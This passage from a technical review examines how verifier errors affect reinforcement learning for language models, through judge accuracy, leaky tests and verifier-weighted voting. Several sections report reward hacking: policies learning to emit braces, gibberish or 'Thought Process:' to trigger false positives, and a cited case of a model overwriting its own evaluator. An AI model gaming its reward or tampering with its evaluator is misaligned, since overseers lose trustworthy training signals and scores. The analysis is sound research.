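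With the 4B judge, the policy's true score peaked after about five passes through the exercises, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. This is what we would expect if the policy learned to write programs that the judge wrongly accepts.

However, the two runs don't prove that this happened. The judge's reward comes from the training exercises and the true score from the held-out ones, so the policy may have improved on the first set while getting worse on the second. Precision also depends on how often the policy is right, so the 4B judge's precision could be lower partly because the policy was weaker. Plesner and colleagues could have separated the effect of the policy from that of the judge by having both judges grade the same programs.

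Plesner and colleagues don't know which version of the training code each judge run used. An early version gave a rollout without code a reward of 0, and any rollout with properly formatted code at least 0.17. A later version gave missing code −0.25 and had no minimum reward for properly formatted code.

Finally, they trained only once with each judge. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, ten runs used the same judge and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed on MATH problems, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. If finding an exploit depends on chance, one run per judge can't show how dangerous either judge is.

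### Does a judge's benchmark accuracy predict the outcome?

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracies of 81% and 92% separate harmful judges from useful ones. Both figures come from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), where they are the scores of two judges, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on a fixed benchmark. The benchmark contains 2,000 answers from 22 models to questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and at least two people checked each answer. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge sees the reference solution.

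Yan and colleagues used these two judges and three other verifiers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a different set of difficult mathematics problems. Because exactly half of the benchmark answers are correct, accuracy converts directly into J, which is twice the accuracy minus 1:

| Verifier | Accuracy on the benchmark | J on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
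| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |

The policy improved markedly with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B as judges, but Yan and colleagues write that weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability". They present the training results as curves and do not give a threshold score. No judge in the experiment scored between 81% and 92%, so any threshold could lie anywhere in that range, and it would apply only to this policy and training set.

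An accuracy threshold would also depend on which answers the benchmark contains. Math-Verify is right on 86% of the numerical answers, slightly more often than Qwen3-1.7B, but on only 52% of the answers written in words, which it wasn't built to compare. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 harder answers on which five strong models disagreed. On these, Qwen3-4B fell to 72.4% and Qwen3-1.7B to 51.5%, while Math-Verify reached 76.0%. Since 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, a program that rejects everything would score 70.9%.

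If a judge with a J of 0.62 did make the policy worse, random errors can't be the reason, because with random errors the policy should still have improved, only more slowly. Two possible explanations are that the judge was much less reliable on the policy's answers to hard mathematics problems than on the benchmark, and that the policy learned to trigger the judge's false positives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Yan and colleagues list detecting such exploits as an open problem.

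They also used verifiers as filters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each training question, a verifier selected some of them, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate the selection. Llama-3.1-8B did better on three mathematics tests when trained on gpt-oss-20b's selection than when trained on that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73% on the benchmark. Here the policy can't adapt to the verifier's weaknesses during training, because another model has already written all the solutions.

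### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based verifier with several language models in training runs with Qwen2.5-7B. In every run, the rule-based verifier, Math-Verify, checked the answers first. In some runs, a language model then rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. One of these models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier. To improve its verdicts, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o.

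On a fixed set of answers that the rule had not accepted, the fine-tuning raised the judge's TPR from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. A third judge, general-verifier, came from another research group and did better, with a TPR of 86% and a precision of 90%.

The next table shows the best score in each run. The first two columns of results are averages over six mathematics tests, with one column for each of two training datasets. The last column is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after training on questions from physics, finance and other fields.

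| Verifier during training | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science and other fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then the original DeepSeek judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

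The rule's false negatives moderately reduced the trained models' scores. Training with the rule alone ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the best run on each dataset, and more training did not close the gap on DeepScaleR. The gap was largest on the science questions, where the rule recognized only 47% of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' audit. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar comparison from another study, in which a policy scored 51.8 with a rule-based verifier and 54.5 when the researchers corrected the verifier's false negatives.

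The fine-tuned judge caused a different problem. On DeepScaleR, training went well for about 450 steps. Then the judge's reward rose sharply while the true reward, which Huang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions per checkpoint, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text. Accuracy on the mathematics tests then collapsed. The table doesn't show this because it gives each run's best score, which for DeepScaleR came before the collapse.

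On the other two datasets, the reward and GPT-4o's verdicts diverged earlier, after about 400 and 200 steps. The science run is the clearest case of harm in the study, since even its best score was half a point below the untrained model's. A difference that small could be chance, but training with the rule alone had raised the score by 5 points. Adding a second judge can't reduce the number of correct answers the verifier accepts, so the damage must have come from false positives.

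More accurate judges are not generally easier to exploit. The fine-tuned judge was both more accurate and easier to exploit than the model it came from, but general-verifier was more accurate than either, and the policy did not exploit it. xVerify-3B, another accurate judge, outputs only a verdict, without reasoning. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 was still at its highest at the end of the run.

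Direct attacks on the judges also did not predict which would fail. When Huang and colleagues submitted gibberish as an answer, the original DeepSeek judge accepted it in 20.8% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 10.6%, yet only the fine-tuned judge failed in training. With empty symbols, the rates were 23.6% and 29.5%, a difference that hardly explains why only one judge failed. These rates are averages over several variants of each attack, whereas a policy can settle on the variant that works best. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaws in the original judge. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger policy.

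### Programming tests that let wrong programs through

Some verifiers with many false positives do no visible damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment by Chuyifei Zhang on the natural gaps in MBPP's unit tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds for each of two rewards. Under the leaky reward, a program had to pass the original tests, about three per task. Under the hardened reward, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same. Zhang scored both policies on held-out tasks using the larger type of test set.

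Before the experiment, Zhang decided to treat the leaky tests as no worse than the hardened ones if they lowered held-out accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with the hardened tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Models trained with either set of tests did better than the untrained model. In two other model families, the upper bound was also below 1.5 points.

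The scoring probably favored the policy trained on the hardened tests, because the held-out tasks used the same kind of tests. This makes the small gap more convincing. But the larger test sets contain errors too, so the comparison doesn't show how far either policy was from one trained with a perfect verifier.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so someone watching only the reward would have overestimated the policy. However, the wrongly accepted programs had little effect on what the policy learned. In the earlier audit, roughly half of these programs were actually wrong, and the share was also large in the other two model families (45% and 63%).

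Several of Zhang's observations suggest that the policy was not learning to exploit the tests:

- False positives were as common in the first steps as later on.
- The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs.
- In the largest group of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of cheating, such as code written to detect a test.
- The errors clustered on particular tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

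Like a wrong entry in an answer key, these errors recur every time, but they mislead the policy less. A test set with gaps normally accepts correct programs too, so J on that task can fall to 0 but not below. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one task is also usually useless for other tasks.

The one sign of local damage came from the first model family, where the policy improved less on held-out tasks with leaky tests when it had trained on the leaky reward. Zhang found this in an exploratory analysis, and the other two families did not clearly confirm it. The whole result is also limited to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models with longer training may find ways to exploit the tests that these models did not.

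### Why the outcomes differed so much

The next table compares the runs for which both a starting score and a result with a better verifier are available. It is in percentage points and uses final scores from Plesner and colleagues and best scores from Huang and colleagues.

| Run | Main errors | Change from the untrained model | Gap to the better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, mathematics (DeepScaleR) | rejects correct answers in unusual formats | +14.0 | −2.3 |
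| Rule, science and other fields | rejects more than half of the correct answers | +5.0 | −3.6 |
| 30B judge, Python | not known in detail | +38.2 | −1.5 |
| 4B judge, Python | accepts wrong programs | +16.5 | −23.2 |
| Rule and fine-tuned judge, science and other fields | accepts answers that don't address the question | −0.5 | −9.1 |

The number of errors at the start does not explain this pattern. The rule rejected more than half of the correct science answers and still improved the policy, while adding the fine-tuned judge, which accepted some of those rejected answers, eliminated the gain. The leaky tests in Zhang's experiment likewise accepted many wrong programs with little effect on held-out accuracy.

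In the harmful cases where researchers identified the cause, the verifier rewarded one kind of bad answer on many different questions. A policy can write an opening brace without knowing anything about the question, and once it has learned to do so, every further question reinforces the habit. By contrast, the false positives in Zhang's experiment were specific to particular tasks. False negatives alone can't create this problem. This pattern agrees with Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, but in the runs in this section, researchers varied whole verifiers rather than single properties, so other differences may have contributed.

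Gupta and Joshi's survey describes more cases of this kind. In one, a judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

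Verifiers that are ordinary programs can have such flaws too. Gupta and Joshi also describe a logic benchmark on which the policy had to find the rule behind some examples. The program checked only whether the policy's answer gave each example the right label, so the policy learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. True performance stopped improving after about 250 steps, although the program never misjudged a label.

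The most extreme failure in the survey came from a setup in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Phi-4-mini ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. In another study with a similar setup, the model did this in only two of eight runs when it had not seen examples beforehand. Whether a flaw ruins training can vary from run to run, as it did in the ten runs against a single judge.

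A run without visible exploitation is limited evidence that a verifier is safe. If Huang and colleagues had stopped their DeepScaleR run after 400 steps, the fine-tuned judge would have looked harmless. Step counts are also hard to compare across studies, because Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts for each batch of questions, while Plesner and colleagues sampled 768. A policy that samples more answers, or starts out more capable, has more chances to produce an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts.

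## How weighting votes by a verifier can promote a wrong answer

In the training runs described so far, the verifier's verdict was the reward, and the worst damage came from policies that learned to trigger false positives. In verifier-weighted voting, the verdicts only help choose the pseudo-label, but training can go wrong even if the policy never learns to trigger false positives. If the verdicts make a wrong answer win where a plain majority vote would have picked the correct one, training on that question goes worse than it would have without a verifier.

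### When a correct answer wins

Liao and colleagues give a rejected rollout one vote and an accepted rollout ω votes, where ω, the verification weight, is at least 1. Suppose an answer appears in a share π of the rollouts, and the verifier accepts a share s of those. The accepted ones contribute π · s · ω and the rejected ones π · (1 − s), so the answer's weight is

π(1 + (ω − 1)s)

For the correct answer, s is the verifier's TPR on that question. For a wrong answer, s can be above or below the FPR, because the FPR is an average over all wrong answers.

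Let π*c* and s*c* stand for the correct answer and π*w* and s*w* for a wrong rival. The correct answer gets more weight if

π*w* / π*c* < (1 + (ω − 1)s*c*) / (1 + (ω − 1)s*w*)

The left side is the rival's lead in a plain vote. The right side is how much more a vote for the correct answer counts, on average, than a vote for the rival. To win, the correct answer has to meet this condition against every rival.

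At ω = 1 the right side is 1, and the rule is a plain majority vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if the policy produces a wrong answer more often than the correct one, such a vote almost always picks the wrong answer, given enough samples. When ω is very large, the rejected rollouts no longer matter and the right side approaches s*c* / s*w*. This is hard filtering, a majority vote among only the rollouts the verifier accepts.

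In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version for verifiers that give scores. As the number of samples grows, the weighted vote converges on the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. More samples make the outcome more predictable, but they don't change which answer has the largest product.

### A rescue

Rounded to whole numbers, the earlier count of verdicts gave Liao and colleagues' verifier a J of 0.30. Its published accuracy (73.2%), precision (25.0%) and TPR (51.5%) give a more exact value. Let x be the share of rollouts that are correct. The verifier accepts 0.515x correct rollouts, and because these make up a quarter of everything it accepts, it also accepts 3 · 0.515x = 1.545x incorrect ones. It wrongly rejects 0.485x. These mistakes add up to 2.03x, which must equal the error rate of 26.8%, so x is 0.132, which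 gives

FPR = 1.545 · 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.235

J = 0.515 − 0.235 = 0.28

Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong answer at this same rate of 0.235. At ω = 5, a vote for the correct answer counts 1 + 4 · 0.515 = 3.06 on average, and a vote for a wrong one counts 1.94. The correct answer therefore wins on average if a wrong answer has less than 3.06 / 1.94 = 1.58 times as many votes. As ω grows, this limit approaches 0.515 / 0.235 = 2.19.

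Liao and colleagues measured the same verifier on the rollouts of two other policies, and the same calculation gives these limits:

| Policy | Correct rollouts | TPR | FPR | J | Largest lead overturned, ω = 5 | Largest lead overturned, very large ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13% | 0.515 | 0.235 | 0.28 | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 0.591 | 0.231 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 2.56 |
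| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 0.407 | 0.164 | 0.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

J is lowest for Qwen3-4B, but the verifier can overturn larger vote leads for that model than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When ω is large, the ratio of TPR to FPR limits how large a lead the verifier can overturn. The same ratio sets the limit when a verifier filters training data.

In a large vote, weighting can only help if all wrong answers share one FPR and J is positive. A correct answer that already leads keeps its lead, and a higher ω lets the correct answer overtake a leading wrong answer in more cases. Weighting can do harm when the verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than others, or when there are too few votes.

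### A failure

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly half of the time, but in an unusual form that the verifier accepts only 30% of the time. Another 35% of the rollouts share one wrong answer, which the verifier accepts 60% of the time. The remaining rollouts give scattered wrong answers. At ω = 5 the weights are

correct answer: 0.50 · (1 + 4 · 0.3) = 1.10

wrong answer: 0.35 · (1 + 4 · 0.6) = 1.19

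The wrong answer wins, although the correct one would have won a plain vote 50 to 35. The result changes at ω = 3.5, below which the correct answer wins.

Under a plain vote, each correct rollout would have an advantage of +1.00. Under the weighted vote, each gets −0.73, while rollouts with the winning wrong answer get +1.36. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common, and once it also leads the plain vote, going back to ω = 1 no longer helps.

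The verifier's J on this question is negative, though its average over all questions may be well above zero. Weighting can also promote a wrong answer when J on the question is positive. Suppose 40% of the rollouts are correct and the verifier accepts half of them. One wrong answer has 30% of the votes, and the verifier accepts 80% of the rollouts that give it. It rejects all the other wrong answers. The FPR is then 0.40 and J is +0.10, but at ω = 5 the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 1.26 to 1.20.

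This example contradicts an informal remark by Wu and colleagues that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than plain voting as long as the verifier gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Weighted voting did do better throughout their experiments, but a higher average score for correct solutions does not guarantee this. J compares correct rollouts with all incorrect ones together, whereas the correct answer wins a vote only if its weighted total is higher than that of each wrong answer.

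### Why verifiers accept some wrong answers more readily

Liao and colleagues' verifier may use a rollout's reasoning as a hint when it writes its program. Running the program exposes arithmetic errors. But if the rollout misread the question and the verifier repeats the mistake, the program reproduces the wrong answer and the verifier accepts it.

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models misread questions in this way when checking their own answers to mathematics problems. In one problem, each mowing of a lawn after the fourth earned 4 dollars. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted 4 dollars for every mowing. In 83% of 41 checks on problems with an altered condition, the model discussed the alteration but still approved a solution that misused it.

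Other studies also found that verifiers tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models and had each model judge all of them without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. A wrong answer that many rollouts share may come from a natural misreading, so a verifier similar to the model may well accept it more often than a rare wrong answer. None of these studies directly tested whether verifiers accept common wrong answers more often than rare ones.

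According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), verifiers also accept fewer correct answers on harder problems, partly because they compare them with their own incorrect solutions. In the hard group of problems, 39.1% of false negatives involved this mistake. Hard questions can therefore combine a low s*c* with a high s*w*, as in the failure above.

### Verdicts that carry no information

If the verifier accepts every answer equally often, then s*c* equals s*w* and the right side of the condition is 1, so the weights don't shift the expected result. They still make the vote noisier, because a few rollouts with extra votes can decide the outcome by chance.

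Liao and colleagues' smallest verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, came close to this. It often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to check, so the answer was accepted. At other times it wrote code that didn't run. If it had copied every answer, all rollouts would have had the same weight, as in an unweighted vote. Because it copied some answers and wrote broken code for others, the extra votes went to rollouts almost at random.

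A standard formula for weighted samples measures the loss:

effective number of votes = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the verifier accepts a random half of 64 rollouts and ω is 5. The weights add up to 32 · 5 + 32 · 1 = 192, and their squares add up to 32 · 25 + 32 · 1 = 832. The effective number of votes is 192² / 832 ≈ 44, so the 64 weighted votes are about as reliable as 44 equal ones. If the correct answer has 40% of the votes and its only serious rival has 30%, the correct answer's chance of winning drops from about 83% to 79%.

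The loss depends on how many rollouts the verifier accepts:

| Share accepted at random | Effective votes out of 64, ω = 5 | Effective votes out of 64, hard filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 32 |
| 27% | 37 | 17 |
| 5% | 42 | 3 |

The 27% in the middle row is the verifier's overall acceptance rate in the rescue example. At ω = 5, the effective number is at least about 36 at any acceptance rate. With hard filtering, the effective number is the number of accepted rollouts, which can be close to zero.

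### Soft weights and hard filtering

A moderate ω gives more weight to the answers the verifier accepts but still counts the ones it rejects, whereas hard filtering discards every rejected answer. The next table shows roughly how often the correct answer would win with 64 rollouts if all verdicts were independent. In the rescue case, the correct answer has 20% of the votes and a wrong one has 30%, and the verifier accepts them at the rates given above, 0.515 for the correct answer and 0.235 for the wrong one. The failure case is the 50-to-35 example.

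| Case | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 5 | Hard filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 13% | 30% | 54% | 73% |
| Failure | 91% | 70% | 41% | 21% |

Hard filtering helps most when the verifier favors the correct answer, but it also does the most damage when the verifier favors a wrong one. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which case a given question resembles. A moderate weight rescues fewer correct answers that would have lost the vote, but it does less damage when the verifier is wrong.

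Hard filtering is also unreliable when few rollouts pass. Suppose 50 of 64 rollouts are correct, the other 14 share a wrong answer, and the verifier accepts each rollout with 4% probability, whether or not it is correct. On average, it accepts two correct rollouts and 0.56 wrong ones. In 9% of cases, it accepts more wrong rollouts than correct ones, so the wrong answer wins. In another 7%, it accepts nothing, so there is no pseudo-label. At ω = 5, the wrong answer could win only if the verifier accepted at least ten more wrong rollouts than correct ones, which almost never happens.

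Low precision can also be a serious problem. If only one rollout passes the verifier, its answer becomes the pseudo-label, and at 25% precision that answer is usually wrong.

With a finite weight, a wrong answer can win even when the verifier is perfect. Such a verifier accepts every correct rollout and no wrong ones, but at ω = 5 the correct answer still loses if a wrong answer has more than five times as many votes. Hard filtering would find the correct answer as long as one rollout reached it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) similarly proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting keeps falling short of the best available answer however many samples it uses, even with exact scores. The best weight therefore depends on the verifier. Liao and colleagues used a noisy one and got better training results with moderate weights than with hard filtering.

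### The classical weights for independent voters

The question of how much weight each voter deserves is much older than language models. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the classical answer. Suppose a group chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The group is most often right if a voter who is correct with probability a gets the weight

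log(a / (1 − a))

A voter who is right half of the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. In an example by Shapley and Grofman, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the two best voters alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two best voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

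Repeated samples from one model are equally accurate voters, so without a verifier they should all count the same, as Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, point out. A verdict changes this, because an accepted rollout is more likely to be correct than a rejected one. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best weights for this situation. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, they are

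accepted rollout: log(TPR / FPR) + log r

rejected rollout: log((1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)) + log r

where r is how many times as often the policy gives the correct answer as any particular wrong one. With the verifier from the rescue example, the verdict adds 0.78 to an accepted vote and takes 0.46 from a rejected one (in natural logarithms). The ideal ω, which is the ratio of the two weights, then changes from question to question. It is 1.7 if r is 10, 2.9 if r is 3, and 6.2 if r is 2. If r is below 1.58, a rejected rollout should count against its own answer, which no positive ω allows.

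Kuang and colleagues tested 35 combinations of a language model and a scoring model. The best weights varied widely between questions but were consistently negative for low-scoring answers. Weights fitted to questions with known answers matched the accuracy of ordinary score-weighted voting with 21% to 37% of the computation. Majority-vote training has no known answers, so it can't fit weights this way. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that estimated weights approach the ideal ones only if each voter has a long enough record.

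The formula by Kuang and colleagues also assumes that all wrong answers are equally common. Under that assumption, if r is above 1, the correct answer is the most common one, and a large plain vote would find it anyway. Their weights reduce the effect of chance in small votes, but the derivation doesn't cover cases where a wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

### How shared errors break the rule

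Adding log-odds weights treats each vote as independent evidence. If 22 rollouts misread a question in the same way and the verifier accepts them all for the same reason, the vote counts one mistake 22 times. Under the formula from Xin's audit, 64 votes whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to fewer than nine independent votes. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* applies the same formula to human experts.

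Sometimes no set of weights gives the best decision rule. In another example by Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the group should reject a unanimous verdict and follow a majority of two to one. Weighted voting can't do this, because an extra vote never counts against the option it supports. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters with related errors into blocs and giving each bloc one weight. For rollouts, a bloc could be all those based on the same interpretation of the question.

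The size of the majority that a verifier can safely overturn therefore depends on whether its verdicts are independent. Agrawal and colleagues sampled four answers per question and found that an answer with three votes was correct 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. By their calculation, a single verdict justifies choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer only if the verifier's true positive rate is more than 32.4 times its false positive rate. If the votes split two, one and one, the ratio has to be above 9.7 to justify choosing a one-vote answer.

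The small models that checked their own answers had ratios of 1.3 to 1.6, and weighting votes by their verdicts lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points compared with a plain vote. A much larger model had ratios of 11.8 to 48.9 and improved accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points. These results are for choosing a final answer, without training.

The verifier of Liao and colleagues has ratios of 2.2 to 2.6, far below either threshold. It can still justify overturning a clear majority if it accepts several rollouts with the same answer and its mistakes are independent, because the ratios then multiply. Five independent acceptances at a ratio of 2.19 are as strong as one with a ratio of about 50, but five acceptances that all have the same cause are no stronger evidence than one of them alone.

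## Experiments that add a verifier to majority-vote training

The baseline for these experiments is majority-vote training without a verifier. It works well in short runs on small sets of questions but breaks down in long runs on large sets.

### How training can work when most labels are wrong

Zuo and colleagues train a policy on the test questions without their answers. For each question, a majority vote over 64 rollouts sets the pseudo-label, and the policy then learns from 32 of those rollouts. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training this way on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which an incorrect rollout correctly gets a reward of 0 because its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong.

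Lucky hits are common when wrong answers differ from one another. Here the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of answers. All rewards are right on the 37% of questions with correct labels, so an overall reward accuracy of 92% means that about 87% of rewards were right on the other questions. For example, 64 rollouts on one of those other questions might include 6 with the winning wrong answer, 2 with the correct answer, and 56 with other wrong answers. Those 56 then get the right reward, and the other 8 get the wrong one.

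The 92% is less reassuring than it seems because it is plain accuracy. The model solved only 12.9% of these questions before training, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. In the example, the vote accepts none of the correct rollouts and 6 of the 62 incorrect ones, so J is −0.10. Across all 64 rollouts, the winning wrong answer would get an advantage of +3.11 and the correct answer −0.32, so training on that question would favor the wrong answer even though most rewards are right.

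Most of the improvement can instead come from the questions with correct labels. If the policy only learned to give its initial winning answers every time, its accuracy would rise from 12.9% to 37%, but it reached 40.2%. Other runs exceeded the initial vote by more. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that of its first majority votes. As the policy improves, it also produces better labels, and what it learns on one question can help on another.

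### Collapse in longer runs

Majority-vote training strengthens preferences that the policy already has. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) models each round as a trade-off between the reward and a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the answer that wins the vote by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, a winning answer that starts at 30% would reach 54% after one round, 76% after two and 90% after three. Real updates are smaller, but if the same answer keeps winning, the policy eventually gives it every time, whether or not it is correct.

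He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training did at least as well as training with correct labels. Later, the rollouts increasingly agreed with one another, while test scores and the accuracy of the rewards fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts mostly affected when this happened. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, in which the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

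In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a policy trained on few problems learns to repeat particular answers without changing its general behavior much.

Another run used 32 problems chosen because the initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, yet the policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved.

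### Correct answers that disappear

An average score can also hide losses. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, they classified 21.6% of problems as degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but got worse at them, and only 0.7% as newly learned.

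Their most striking example is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report that Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, while its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems where it got worse, the share of correct rollouts fell by 63 points on average, which by itself would lower the overall average by 34 points. Only the newly learned problems, 0.2% of the total, improved. Perhaps the scores come from the best checkpoint and the counts from the end of training.

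*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of lost answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems by majority vote and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average accuracy with one attempt rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.7%. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 63.3% to 51.3%, whereas training with correct labels raised it to 70.2%. Majority-vote training had removed correct answers that the model used to find occasionally.

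A verifier's timing matters because it can give extra votes only to answers that the policy still produces. Lin and colleagues tracked how often the winning answer to a problem changed from one step to the next. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama-3.2-3B's samples were correct while the winning answers were still changing often, and 3.3% were correct once those answers had settled. Problems that had degraded rarely recovered.

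### How executed code enters the vote

Breaking a false consensus requires information from outside the vote. Formal proof checks or a few purchased labels can provide it, but Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, uses executed code. It runs a program written to check each rollout and gives the rollout extra votes if the program prints the same answer.

The main verifier is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model. Its prompt contains the problem, the rollout, and instructions to write one block of code that prints only the final result. According to the prompt, the code should recompute the answer from the problem if possible, without assuming that the rollout is correct, and should not print a fixed value. Because the verifier may still use the rollout as a hint, it is partly a second solver that has seen a proposed solution. On its own, it scores only 1.7% on AIME.

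Everything else follows Zuo and colleagues' procedure. The policy doesn't need the verifier after training, so it can answer a new question in one attempt without running code.

### The main results

Liao and colleagues trained five policies on each of three benchmarks. In the table, the first number is the score after training with a plain vote and the second is the score with the weighted vote.

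| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

The weighted vote did better in all 15 comparisons, by 2.3 points on average. The largest gain, which Liao and colleagues report as 31.6%, is 5 points on a 30-question test, or one and a half questions.

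Only three of the 15 gains exceed both scores' reported standard deviations. The fact that all 15 comparisons favor the verifier is stronger evidence than any single gain. If the verifier made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 33,000 times. But the comparisons are not independent, because they share models and questions. The researchers also compared different vote weights on the same tests they used for the final scores.

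They also took some baseline scores from Zuo and colleagues' paper instead of retraining those models, and baselines can vary a lot between studies. For Llama-3.2-3B trained with a plain vote, Zuo and colleagues report 61.6% on MATH-500 and Lin and colleagues report 52.1%, a difference larger than any gain in the table. For Qwen3-4B, however, the baselines of Liao and colleagues and Lin and colleagues agree to within a point on all three benchmarks. The verifier probably helps these policies, but the size of each gain is uncertain.

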